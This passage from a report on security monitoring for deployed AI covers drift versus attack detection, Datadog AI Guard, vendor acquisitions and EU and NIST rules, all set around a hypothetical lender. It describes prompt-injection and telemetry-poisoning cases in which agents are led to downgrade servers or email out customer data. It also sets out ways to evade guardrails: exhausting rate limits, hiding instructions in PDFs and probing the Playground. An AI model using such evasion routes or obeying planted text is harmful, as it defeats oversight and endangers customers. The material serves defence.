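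The lender can let untrusted records trigger an investigation or a small, reversible step. Any larger or irreversible step should require approval, or evidence that outsiders can't influence. The table applies this rule to three common responses.

| Response | How an attacker could exploit it | What untrusted records may trigger | What should require more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Cause drift, then supply the new training data | Training a candidate model in isolation | Putting the candidate into service or replacing the baseline |
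| Rolling back | Make the current model look faulty to bring back a weaker one | Return to the previous version, if it is signed and still approved | Return to any older version |
| Blocking | Provoke bad answers to shut down the service | A short block on the account or tool involved | Shutting down the whole assistant |

The lender should test a retrained model on records whose origin has been verified, because test data from the same traffic as the training data could contain the same poison. The lender can also limit how much data any one source contributes. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker falsely reports that safe libraries fail and a malicious one works, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The paper suggests checking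 whether one customer or access key accounts for most of the reported failures, whether the platform received the same events the application sent, and whether anyone has changed the definition of success.

Downgrading to an older version was the harmful repair that worked most often in Pasquini and colleagues' trials, probably because it resembles what engineers normally do. It can also seem safe because the company has used the older version before. The list of approved versions should be stored where the agent can't edit it, and the lender should remove a version as soon as it learns of a serious flaw.

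Blocking has to be fast to prevent harm. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines built a switch that can block traffic to an AI agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. If the lender had such a switch, an attacker might be able to trigger it with few requests. In the earlier example, 3% of 1,000 daily conversations were faulty and the threshold was 5%. Provoking 22 more faulty conversations would raise the share to 52 in 1,022, or 5.1%. If the lender counted each verified customer only once, the attacker would need 22 accounts. The lender could also transfer customers to human staff during a shutdown, so they would still get help if the alarm was false.

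An attacker may also want to prevent a response. Pasquini and colleagues note in their 2025 version that poisoned telemetry could make an agent overlook real incidents. The lender shouldn't let an agent close a security alert just because a log entry contains a harmless explanation.

Comparing different kinds of telemetry offers limited protection. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends checking whether logs, metrics and traces are consistent, but warns that they can agree and still be wrong. In Pasquini and colleagues' attack, the errors were real, so the metrics would confirm that something was failing but would not show that the explanation was false. To check the explanation, the lender would need evidence about the supposed cause, such as the server's actual settings or a test of the proposed repair on an isolated copy.

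The lender should enforce all these limits outside the agent, because a model misled by planted text may also ignore its instructions. Shah suggests a separate program that lets the agent read records freely, requires a person's approval for changes, and blocks the most dangerous commands. The approval screen should show the original log entry beside the proposed repair and mark any text that came from outside. An engineer could then see that the recommendation to downgrade a server came from the username in a failed login.

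## Products that combine monitoring and security

A company that doesn't want to build such checks can buy a product that combines monitoring with security. Datadog, which investigated the LiteLLM attack, sells a monitoring platform for AI applications and a guardrail that can block their requests. It has published enough about both to show how they work together. Three other large vendors bought monitoring companies in 2026, for different reasons.

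### Datadog's two products

Datadog's monitoring product, Agent Observability (formerly LLM Observability), stores traces of AI applications. Customers can run evaluators on the traces to score replies that an assistant has already sent. According to Datadog's *Evaluations*, a customer can describe a standard in ordinary language and have a language model judge each reply against it. For questions with a definite answer, such as whether a tool returned nothing, the customer can write a short program instead.

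Few of the built-in evaluators concern attacks. Mooney's earlier article, *Abusing AI interfaces*, showed the product flagging toxic messages and a prompt injection aimed at a database. Datadog's *Managed Evaluators* now lists only two evaluators, one that flags replies in a different language from the question and one that looks for sensitive information. Customers could still write their own evaluator for prompt injection, but Datadog directs those who want protection against it to a separate product, AI Guard.

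AI Guard works while the assistant is still handling a request. Suppose someone asks the lender's assistant for another customer's payment details. Datadog's *AI Guard*, the product's documentation, describes these steps:

1. Software in the assistant sends AI Guard the whole conversation, including the system prompt, around each model call and each tool call.
2. A fast classifier screens the conversation. If it finds nothing suspicious, the check ends there.
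3. If the classifier flags the conversation, a large language model examines it more closely.
4. AI Guard returns "allow" or "deny", with a reason.
5. If the lender has turned on blocking, a "deny" stops the assistant before it looks up the payment details.

A check typically takes less than a tenth of a second. AI Guard sorts what it finds into 11 categories of attack, including instructions planted in documents, attempts to read passwords, and attempts to send data to an outside address. Each category describes something an attacker does, which a drift alert usually doesn't, so it is much clearer which attacks AI Guard covers. But it evaluates only text and images in conversations, so it wouldn't protect the loan model, which receives an applicant's figures. None of the 11 categories covers a replaced model file either.

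Each check adds a record of the content, the decision and the reason to a trace that the two products share. Bordeau, Mola and George explain in *Protect agentic AI applications with Datadog AI Guard* that these records link automatically to the matching trace in the monitoring product. An analyst who sees a blocked request can therefore look up what the assistant had read just before it. Separate detection rules alert the security team to patterns, such as several denials from one service in a short time.

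By default, Datadog keeps the searchable records for 15 days. To investigate in June what an intruder did in March, the lender would need to have chosen a longer period or exported copies.

AI Guard is also quite new. Datadog's *Custom Agent Runtime Protection* offers it as a paid programme with limited availability for companies that build their own agents. The version for coding agents is in preview.

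### What application logs failed to show

Datadog also used AI Guard to monitor its own agents. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that application logs could record an agent's final request to another system without showing what led to it. At the lender, such a log might show that the assistant had sent a customer's file to an outside address, but not that the instruction to do so came from a help page it had just fetched. The article promotes AI Guard, and one of its writers works in product marketing, but it gives specific examples of what the logs left out.

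If an agent uses an engineer's access key to read a customer database, the database records the read under that key. An investigator can't tell from that record whether the engineer asked for the data or the agent acted alone. Levine and colleagues recommend recording the person who started the session, the agent that made the request, and the identity that the database accepted.

They also found AI applications that sent requests directly to model providers instead of going through Datadog's approved gateway. An inventory based on gateway traffic would have missed these applications. The same problem could affect a lender that relied on its LiteLLM gateway to find out which teams were using language models.

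Even a complete record of prompts and answers can miss an attack. Datadog's researchers reproduced one that used a malicious skill, a package of instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. The skill contained a command that sent the user's GitHub access key to the attacker. The command ran while the software was preparing the skill, before the model received any text. The model then refused to follow the skill, so a trace of the conversation alone would show only the refusal, even though the attacker already had the key.

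Levine and colleagues linked events from the same session to find attacks that no single event reveals. One of their rules matches sessions in which a prompt seems to request private data and a tool result contains passwords or certain personal details. They left out ordinary email addresses, which agents handle all the time. They treat a match as a lead because it doesn't prove that the data left the company. An investigator would need to find the data in a reply or in a request to an outside server to prove that.

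They are equally cautious about unusual behaviour. A sudden rise in cost or token usage can support an investigation, but they advise against raising a security alert unless the agent also broke a policy or did something risky. This reduces false alarms, but an attack whose only sign is unusual behaviour would not trigger an alert.

### Requests that AI Guard lets through

By default, AI Guard only monitors. It records a "deny" decision but lets the request continue. Bordeau and colleagues suggest starting this way so that customers can find false alarms before they turn on blocking. That is sensible, but a lender that never turned on blocking would have detection without prevention.

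Datadog also limits each customer organisation to 700 checks or 14 million tokens a minute. Above either limit, AI Guard stops checking, and its ready-made integrations let the model and tool calls continue. An attacker could try to cause this deliberately. If each message to the lender's assistant led to four checks, 175 messages a minute, or about three a second, would reach the limit. Very long conversations would reach it with fewer messages. At 100,000 tokens per check, the token limit allows 140 checks a minute, which 35 messages would use up. Because the limits cover the whole organisation, a flood of messages to a minor test application could remove the protection from the main assistant.

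The lender could avoid this by calling AI Guard from its own code and refusing any request that AI Guard couldn't check. A flood of messages would then stop the assistant from working. Any automatic shutdown carries the same risk. Limiting how many messages each customer can send would help in both cases, and Datadog can raise the allowance on request.

AI Guard also doesn't read PDF or Word files. If an applicant uploaded a bank statement as a PDF and the assistant passed it straight to a model that can read PDFs, AI Guard wouldn't detect an instruction hidden in the document. If the model then tried to send data to a stranger, AI Guard might still catch the attempt. To have AI Guard check the document itself, the lender would have to extract the text first or submit the pages as images.

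### Three purchases in 2026

All three deals have closed, but the buyers had different aims and have reached different stages of integration.

| Purchase | Price | Completed | Main aim | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronosphere, by Palo Alto Networks | $3.35 billion | January 29, 2026 | Security and automated repair | Planned when the deal closed |
| Galileo, by Cisco | Not disclosed | By September 2026 | Evaluation, with guardrails | On sale as part of Splunk |
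| Arize, by Dynatrace | About $915 million | By October 2, 2026 | Evaluation and performance | To follow over time |

The security company Palo Alto Networks bought Chronosphere, which collects telemetry from large cloud systems, for $3.3 billion (CRN, *Palo Alto Networks Completes $3.3B Acquisition Of Chronosphere For AI Observability Push*). In its announcement, Palo Alto Networks (2026) said it planned to connect Chronosphere to AgentiX, its platform for AI agents, so that agents could find and fix security and IT problems automatically. It also warned customers that unreleased features may arrive late or never, and advised them to base purchases on what is already available. Chronosphere's software for filtering telemetry remained on sale separately.

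Cisco bought Galileo for Splunk, its business that sells software for collecting and searching system records. Galileo's tools score the quality of AI answers and can also block them. TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* reported that Cisco expected the deal to close between late April and late July. Lin's *Splunk Observability + Galileo* later confirmed that it had closed, and Splunk now sells Galileo's technology as Splunk Agent Observability. According to IT-Online's *Cisco enhances Splunk to deliver trusted AI at scale* (2026), by September Cisco had extended this product from customers' own data centres to Splunk's cloud service and Cisco Cloud Control, a shared console for Cisco's products.

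Cisco demonstrated the link to security at a Splunk conference that month. @IT's *「AIがログを取りに行く」時代、SIEMは何のためにある？* (2026), a Japanese report from the event, describes a scenario in which an attacker's prompt made an AI application reveal an access key. Splunk Agent Observability raised an alert and automatically passed it to Splunk Enterprise Security, which the security team uses. An AI agent there ended the compromised session and replaced the key. A security analyst then approved a new rule that blocked a repeat of the attack. The demonstration shows that the products can exchange an alert, but not how many other attacks they would detect, because Cisco chose this one.

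Some security functions remain in separate products. Voice&Data's *Cisco strengthens enterprise AI security with new observability tools* (2026) reports that Cisco announced new evaluation and cost tools for Splunk in November, but offered simulated attacks on AI applications through another product, Cisco AI Defense.

Dynatrace sells software for monitoring and securing applications, but it bought Arize mainly to evaluate AI. *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) lists hallucination rates, answer correctness and data drift among the things Arize measures. In Weston's *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations* (2026), Arize's co-founder Aparna Dhinakaran describes the central problem as measuring the quality of responses. A false answer and a manipulated one may both score badly, but the score doesn't identify an attack.

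In August, Dynatrace signed an agreement to acquire Arize, and *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reported on October 2 that the deal had closed. Dynatrace said it would integrate Arize's capabilities over time and keep supporting both of Arize's existing platforms. In the short term, a customer therefore gets two products from one company.

### Who answers the alert

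Suppose the lender's assistant reveals one customer's balance to another. The operations team sees a fast request with no errors. The data science team sees a wrong answer and may suspect a faulty prompt. The security team would recognise a possible data leak, but it may never receive the alert.

The practitioners and analysts who spoke to TechTarget hadn't settled who should respond. At one very large American company, the observability team is in charge. Steve Koelpin, an engineer there, said new tools are hard to govern when the processes around them are also new. Torsten Volk, an industry analyst, said IT operators are mostly responsible for AI behaviour but don't know where to start monitoring it. Varun Raj, who works for a consulting firm, said security teams get involved where there is a clear risk and governance teams set policy, but nobody is responsible for the whole process.

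Raj described a division of labour that some companies are adopting. The platform team collects the records, the security team decides which signals indicate a risk, and the governance team defines acceptable behaviour. Each team then knows what to prepare, but someone still has to respond outside working hours. NIST's controls would require the lender to name that person or role in advance.

Datadog describes Agent Observability as a tool for developers and researchers, and AI Guard as a tool for security teams. A company could divide its alerts the same way, sending those about blocked requests to security and those about drops in answer quality to developers. This works well when AI Guard recognises the attack. If it doesn't, a drop in quality may be the only sign, so developers need to know when to involve the security team.

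Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026) suggests that observability and security teams are working together more. Oxford Economics surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering for the report in February and March 2026, and 81% said that monitoring AI had increased collaboration between the two teams. The share whose teams exchanged data rose from 74% to 84% in a year. But Cisco sells products to both teams, and the survey didn't include security staff, who might have answered differently. More collaboration also doesn't mean that anyone has decided who responds first.

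### The case for one platform, and what it may miss

Cisco argues that a shared platform would solve much of this problem. According to @IT, Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, told the Splunk conference that separate teams have trouble deciding who should deal with a fault, and that shared data lets them work on it together in real time. Palo Alto Networks makes the same case from the security side, claiming that AI security is "blind" without deep observability. Datadog's products, for example, share a trace, so an analyst doesn't have to match records from two systems by hand.

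Koelpin was more cautious about Cisco's purchase. He told TechTarget that acquisitions work when the new product is fully absorbed into the existing platform, and wondered whether Galileo would become one more screen that nobody wants to manage. The September demonstration addresses part of his concern, since the alert moved between products without anyone copying it. But the demonstration used Cisco's own tools, so it is harder to judge whether this would work as smoothly in a company with other vendors' tools.

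Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, makes a more basic objection. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Inference Server Observability in Kubernetes*, argues that model monitoring can't see attacks on an inference server, the program that runs a model and answers requests. His main example is a set of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server that became public in August 2025:

1. The attacker sends an oversized request that causes an error, and the server reveals the name of a private area of its memory.
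2. The attacker uses one of the server's public functions to register that area for later requests.
3. Those requests can read and change the memory, which eventually lets the attacker run any code on the server.

Hirschberg says that traffic, response times and accuracy would all look normal during the attack. He gives no measurements from an attacked server, and a platform that stored every response might have a record of the revealed name. But a drift score or a latency chart would probably not change, as with the malicious code in a serving container described earlier.

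He recommends recording four things instead: which model files the server loads and from where, the requests its programs make to the operating system, the requests they make to the graphics chip, and the addresses they contact. The record of addresses should also identify the program that made each connection. If the lender's server may download models from an outside site, a firewall will allow connections to that site. Only a record of the program would show whether a connection came from the part that loads models or from an unexpected job.

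ARMO sells software that collects these records, so Hirschberg has a commercial interest in his argument, as Datadog, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks have in theirs. He says companies need both model monitoring and this kind of software. His argument shows that a record of prompts and answers isn't enough, but one vendor could collect both that record and the server's activity and display them together on a single platform.

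The choice of product may depend more on where the model runs than on the vendor. Hirschberg says that customers can't collect the first three records on managed services such as SageMaker, because the cloud provider controls the machines. For the fourth, they can see the destination but not the program. The lender hosts its loan model on SageMaker, so it couldn't follow most of his advice without moving the model. He recommends running sensitive models on the company's own cluster, where ARMO's product can work. The lender would then have to secure and update the servers itself, which a small team might do less well than Amazon.

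### Detection rates and false alarms

The vendors publish more about speed and cost than about accuracy. Datadog's documentation gives the typical duration of a check but no detection or false alarm rate. Lin says Galileo can intercept harmful prompts and outputs in under 200 milliseconds. Voice&Data reports claims that Cisco's newer evaluation models cost up to 98% less than commercial language models and respond 2.5 times faster. Fast, cheap checks make it practical to examine every request, but they are only useful if they are accurate.

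In independent experiments by Shah and by Pasquini and colleagues, similar guardrails from Microsoft, Google and Meta missed nearly all of the text planted in telemetry. These results may not apply to AI Guard, which reads the whole conversation and also checks what the agent tries to do. If AI Guard missed a planted instruction, it could still block the tool call that sent a customer's file to a stranger. Pasquini and colleagues' attack would be harder to recognise. According to Bordeau and colleagues, AI Guard judges whether a tool call fits the agent's assigned goal, and downgrading a faulty program fits the goal of repairing a server.

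An attacker who opened a Datadog account could presumably also practise in AI Guard's Playground, where customers can enter a message and see the verdict, with a probability for each type of violation. The attacker could then reword the message until the probabilities fell. Yang and colleagues' malware attacker had no such feedback. An attacker may also need to get past only the fast classifier, since the language model examines only conversations that the classifier flags. Customers can adjust the sensitivity, so the lender's own settings might still catch a message that passed in the Playground.

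False alarms matter more when a product checks every step. Suppose an ordinary conversation involves ten checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, about 9.6% of conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰) would contain at least one false alarm. At 1,000 conversations a day, AI Guard would interrupt about 96 innocent customers, and if there was one real attack, about 99% of the flagged conversations would be harmless. A rate of 0.1% per check would reduce the interruptions to about ten. Both numbers would probably be lower in practice, because successive checks cover much of the same text and their errors would often coincide.

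The lender can measure its own false alarm rate in monitor-only mode, before any customer is affected. If 300 randomly chosen checks of ordinary conversations produced no false alarm, it could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. To be as confident that the rate was below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 checks with no false alarm. The lender can't estimate its detection rate the same way, because a real attacker would look for an attack that the testers hadn't tried. The testers should therefore be free to study the settings, use the Playground, hide instructions in PDFs and exceed the rate limit.

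## Designs for security monitoring and the rules that apply

A company can use a published design to check what a monitoring product leaves out, or to build the missing parts itself. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, the February 2026 paper with the example of the misled coding agent, lists the records that could reveal 14 threats to a language model application. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build security into every stage of a model's life, from planning to monitoring.

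### Following one planted document

The February paper borrows its approach from endpoint detection and response, in which security teams record activity on a company's computers to spot intrusions and trace their causes. It divides the handling of a request into eight stages and links each threat to the stages where it could leave evidence. It excludes attacks during training and flaws in ordinary software, so it wouldn't cover Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents or the LiteLLM compromise.

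Suppose a customer asks the lender's assistant how to defer a payment, and the assistant fetches a help page that an attacker has edited. The attacker has added a hidden sentence claiming that the customer wants their account statement emailed to a certain address, and the model acts on it. The table's middle column lists records that the paper recommends, and the last column is an inference about this example.

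| Stage | Record | What it would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer sends a question | Text of the question | Nothing unusual |
| 2. The application looks up the available tools | Format and length of the tool service's replies | Nothing unusual |
| 3. The model receives the question and fetches help pages | Each page's source, last update, hash and text, and its position in the prompt | A recently changed page that contains an instruction |
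| 4. The model plans its next steps | Number of steps and tokens | Nothing unusual |
| 5. The application runs the chosen tools | Each tool's inputs, permissions and approvals | An email to an address that isn't the customer's |
| 6. The application assembles the final prompt | Position of the tools' results in the prompt | Nothing unusual |
| 7. The model writes its answer | The answer before any filtering | An ordinary answer about deferring payments |
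| 8. The application delivers the answer | Results of a scan for personal data | Nothing, because the statement left at stage 5 |

Neither of the two useful records proves much alone, because companies often update help pages and customers sometimes change their email addresses. An investigator who can link the changed page to the email that followed has a much stronger case. The paper argues that guardrails miss such connections because they examine individual inputs, outputs or actions. That criticism applies less to a product such as AI Guard, which reads the whole conversation. The paper's list for prompt injection omits stage 4, so the lender should also save the model's plan, which would show when sending the email first became part of it.

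Some of the recommended checks look for suspicious wording, such as commands or a fake end-of-document marker. These would probably miss the text that Pasquini and colleagues planted, which looked like a technical diagnosis. The paper acknowledges that legitimate and malicious instructions can look the same. It also warns that inspecting every record with a language model would slow the application down, so it suggests using simple rules for most records and a model for the doubtful ones.

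Drift is one of the 14 threats. An attacker might flood the assistant with messages containing certain jargon until the system treats that language as normal. To detect this, the paper recommends comparing the embeddings of new messages with a trusted "golden" baseline, for example by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is one of the two terms added together in the PSI formula. A fixed baseline would prevent poisoned data from changing what the system treats as normal.

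Another recommended check is closer to a security rule because it is meant to detect a specific attack. If customers' ratings rise while the assistant breaks its safety policy more often, someone may be rating unsafe answers highly to influence later training.

To detect replaced models, the paper relies on signatures, hashes and a log of changes to the model registry, the store from which servers fetch models. Suppose the lender's server always loads the model tagged "latest". An intruder with the registry's password could move that tag to a poisoned model and wait for the server to restart. The lender could detect this with an alert whenever an account other than its approved build system's moves the tag.

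The paper argues for a position and doesn't measure how well its recommendations work. It reports no detection or false alarm rates, and its numerical thresholds are only examples. The 14 threats include 43 routes of attack, most with two or three recommended records, so a lender that adopted them all would have about 100 checks to maintain. If each check produced a false alarm on one day in 100, and the alarms were independent, the lender would get at least one false alarm on about 63% of days. The lender would do better to start with the few attacks that could cause the most harm.

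### SecMLOps and its case study

Zhang and colleagues' framework divides the work among eight roles, including a SecMLOps engineer who leads security monitoring and incident response. Before building a model, the team considers six kinds of threat to each part of the system, including false identities, tampering and denial of service.

For deployed models, the framework also requires the team to keep a signed record of how it trained each one and a set of verified clean examples equal to at least 10% of the training data. If the team suspects an attack, it must restore the last verified version. The lender could use such a clean set to test a retrained loan model, as long as nobody had since added unverified applications to it.

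To test the framework, Zhang and colleagues applied it to a model that finds pedestrians in photographs for self-driving cars. They used 2,975 training images and 500 test images from German cities, and tried three attacks:

- Data poisoning moved the labelled position of about 10% of pedestrians in the training data to other objects, such as trees or streetlights.
- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculated whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the model's error, then changed every pixel slightly in that direction.
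- DeepFool repeatedly adjusted an image to find the smallest change that would cause a mistake.

The FGSM attack follows this formula:

altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the model's error)

No pixel changed by more than 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.03). To defend the model, Zhang and colleagues mixed patches from different training images, stopped training before the model fitted poisoned examples too closely, trained it on altered images, and transferred what it had learned to another version of the model.

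The table shows the average share of pedestrians that the model missed, counting only those who were reasonably large and visible in the image. The average covers settings that allow between one false detection per 100 images and one per image.

| Attack | Missed without defences | Missed with defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Data poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
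| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped against every attack, but they lowered performance by 1.5 percentage points when nobody was attacking and increased the average time to process an image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. Stronger defences weren't always better. In a separate comparison, doubling the strength of the altered training images raised the miss rate from 16.35% to 23.65% and lengthened training from 320 rounds to 450.

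Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to continuous monitoring, but their experiment doesn't support this. It compared models trained with and without defences and showed that a model can become harder to fool, but it didn't measure how often a monitor detected an attack. Early stopping combined with training on altered images sometimes matched or outperformed the full set of defences, so the lender might not need them all.

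They found that continuous statistical analysis and drift detection used 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12% to 15% more processor time. Nigenda and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 1% for Amazon's data capture, probably because Model Monitor analyses the data in separate jobs.

Like the February paper, the framework treats slow, deliberate changes in the data as a possible attack. It requires the team to check new data for poisoning before retraining, a check that Amazon's automatic retraining doesn't include. It also uses separate baselines for different conditions, such as city streets and motorways. The lender could do the same for branch and online applications, so that an ordinary rise in online business wouldn't look like an attack.

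### An open-source version

The lender wouldn't need to buy a new platform to try these ideas. In *AI Security Monitoring*, a talk at the FOSDEM open-source conference in early 2026, Desseaux proposed building security monitoring from four free tools. Prometheus stores metrics, Loki stores logs, Grafana displays both and sends alerts, and OpenTelemetry collects traces.

Desseaux described three groups of checks. The first uses an autoencoder to find inputs that it can't reconstruct well, much as CADE finds unusual files. The second detects changes in a model's predictions, its confidence and the pattern of requests, which might indicate poisoning or an attempt to copy the model. This group reuses statistics that a drift monitor already calculates, but uses them for security. The third detects prompt injection and other attacks on language models.

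A slow connection prevented him from showing the system under attack in a live demonstration, so he explained it instead. He reported no detection rates. He presented the approach as one layer of defence and warned about false alarms. He also noted that the autoencoder needs training and its baseline needs calibration, so running the tools takes work even if the tools are free.

### Why an application's own records are weak evidence

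Most of the records in these designs come from the application being monitored. A tracing library usually runs in the same process as the assistant, so it shares the assistant's memory and permissions. If malicious code gets into that process, it can email a customer's statement to a stranger and remove the email from the trace before the platform receives it, even if the assistant signs its traces.

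NHIMG's *What breaks when AI agent observability relies only on in-process telemetry?* therefore advises security teams to treat such records as "context, not proof". NHIMG publishes guidance on software and machine identities and sells courses on the subject. The article offers no measurements, but its argument follows from how processes work. It recommends collecting records at separate points and comparing them. The table shows what four of these points could contribute for the lender's assistant.

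| Where the lender collects the record | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the assistant | Prompts, fetched documents, plans and answers | Anything that malicious code has hidden or changed |
| A gateway on another machine | Model and tool calls that pass through it | Calls that bypass it |
| The server's operating system | Programs started, files changed and addresses contacted | The meaning of a prompt, or the content of encrypted traffic |
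| The email service or accounts database | The request it received and the identity behind it | The document or question that led to the request |

A collector in the operating system, such as the one in ModelShield, can record a program's requests to open files or make connections even if the program doesn't report them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends alerts when another program tries to read or change the model's memory, when someone writes to a model file without permission, and when the setting that determines which model the server loads changes unexpectedly.

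These records have large gaps. Code already inside the assistant can change a prompt in memory without making a system call. And if the assistant emails customers all day, the operating system records a malicious email the same way as a legitimate one, since the same program contacts the same mail server. The mail server's log would show the recipient. If that log lists three emails and the assistant's trace lists two, an investigator knows the trace is incomplete.

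An intruder with full control of a server could also turn off the collector or feed it false information. The lender should send its records to another machine immediately and raise an alert if they stop arriving.

Collecting all data from every system would be expensive. NHIMG suggests matching the amount of monitoring to what an agent is allowed to do. An internal assistant that only answers questions about office rules may need little more than its own trace, but an agent that can make payments or export data needs independent records.

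### A combined design

The lender can use all this without building two complete monitoring systems. Its data scientists and security staff both need the loan model's requests and answers, along with the hash of the model file. The lender can collect these once and send copies to two stores:

- The data science store holds a sample of the records, with codes in place of names and account numbers. The platform uses it to calculate drift, accuracy and cost.
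- The security store holds every record, along with records from the gateway, the operating system and the model registry. It has different administrators, write-once storage and a hash chain.

Sharing the collection also creates a weakness, because an intruder who stops it cuts off data to both teams. The security store should therefore raise an alert when a counter skips a number or a source stops sending data.

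Each security rule should name an attack, the record that would reveal it and the person who responds. For a replaced loan model, the record is a hash that isn't on the approved list, and the responder is the security engineer on duty. Data scientists can keep the drift rules, but every drift alert should also start a new integrity check, in which a separate program calculates the hash of the model file instead of trusting the hash that the server reports. The check is safe to automate even if an attacker caused the drift, because it only reads the file.

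The two signals can occur in four combinations:

| Drift alert | Integrity check | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Passed | No sign of a problem | None |
| Yes | Passed | Different customers, a broken data feed or hostile requests | Data scientists investigate, and involve security if a few accounts caused the change |
| No | Failed | A changed file that treats ordinary applicants as before | Security responds immediately |
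| Yes | Failed | A changed file that also changes ordinary decisions | Security responds immediately, and the lender stops automatic approvals |

The third row, which could include a model with a backdoor, is the reason why the integrity alert must not wait for drift.

Suppose the lender has moved the loan model to its own servers. At 2:10 one morning, an account that normally runs backups overwrites the model file, and at 2:14 the server restarts and loads the new one. The lender hasn't configured the server to refuse unapproved models, because it fears an outage. The new file's hash doesn't match the approved model's, so the security engineer gets an alert within seconds. At 3:30, the hourly analysis shows that debt now affects the model's output more than income does. This change lowers the ranking score to 0.87, below Amazon's limit of 0.9. The platform adds this second alert to the open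 incident because both alerts concern the same server and the same hash. The engineer restores the approved model, rescores every application since 2:14, and holds payment on any whose decision has changed.

Whether two alarms make an attack much more likely than one depends on what else could cause both. Suppose that over 2,000 days, attackers replace the model twice and engineers deploy the wrong version 20 times. If the integrity check catches every case, 2 of its 22 alarms come from attacks, or about 9%. If half of the replacements and half of the mistakes also trigger a drift alert, one of the 11 double alarms comes from an attack, which is still about 9%. The drift alert shows that the change affected the lender's decisions, but not who made the change.

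The record of who changed the file is much more informative. If 18 of the 20 mistakes came through the normal deployment system under an engineer's name, only two mistakes remain unexplained. If neither attacker used that system, two of the four unexplained changes are attacks. The joined alert should include the account and program that wrote the file. An intruder might have stolen an engineer's password, so someone should also call the named engineer to confirm they made the change.

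If the model stayed on SageMaker, the lender could get some of this evidence from Amazon's log of who changed the stored model file, but it would have no independent record of what happened on the server afterwards.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include models that assess people's creditworthiness, so three of the Act's articles on monitoring and security would apply to the loan model if the lender served customers in the EU. A customer-service assistant that only answers questions about accounts would probably not be high-risk.

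| Article | Main duty | How drift monitoring could help |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | Captured requests and answers could form part of the log |
| 15 | The system must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Drift alerts can warn of falling accuracy |
| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale or deployment, and check that it still complies | Drift scores could form part of the evidence |

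Article 15 comes closest to answering whether drift monitoring counts as security. Its cybersecurity passage lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these threats. The article neither mentions nor excludes drift monitoring. The lender could present a drift monitor as one way to detect poisoned data, but it would need evidence that the monitor works, as well as other measures to prevent poisoning and repair the damage.

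Article 72 similarly requires providers to check continuing compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A monitoring plan that covered only accuracy and drift would therefore be incomplete.

Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or separate storage, so a company could comply with logs that an intruder could edit. A related article generally requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, whereas Datadog keeps AI Guard's searchable records for 15 days by default.

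These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 72 is in a different chapter from the other two, but it concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice the lender can plan for December 2027.

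### NIST's work on AI monitoring

In the United States, NIST is developing guidance for AI in addition to its general catalogue of security controls.

In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale effects on society. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and security monitoring checks whether it is secure against attacks and misuse. The report's summary gives one example of a difficulty for each category, apparently in the same order. Detecting drift would therefore fall under functionality, and identifying deceptive behaviour under security.

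This supports separate rules for drift and attacks, but it doesn't settle what qualifies as a security measure. Rao and colleagues created the categories to organise discussion, using 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They focus on generative AI but consider the ideas relevant to other models. They also found that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms are at an early stage. When NIST (2026) announced the report, it listed the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the open questions. The lender faces that question when deciding whether its monitoring records are reliable enough to use as evidence.

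NIST's other project could eventually give the lender a more practical answer. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays, which are sets of existing controls selected and adapted for a particular use. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The predictive overlay would suit the loan model, while the assistant would need a generative AI or agent overlay. NIST says the overlays will protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and cover components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings.

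The project was still at an early stage in January 2026. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a discussion draft for predictive AI, NIST asked readers which further controls to include. The project's list of publications that month, in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), contained a catalogue of attacks on machine learning but no finished overlay.

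A finished overlay could help turn a drift score into a security measure by naming the attack that the score should detect. For example, it might make detecting poisoned retraining data an objective and list an unexplained shift in new records as one sign to investigate. Including system monitoring in the overlay wouldn't automatically make the score a security measure, since an overlay adapts existing controls.
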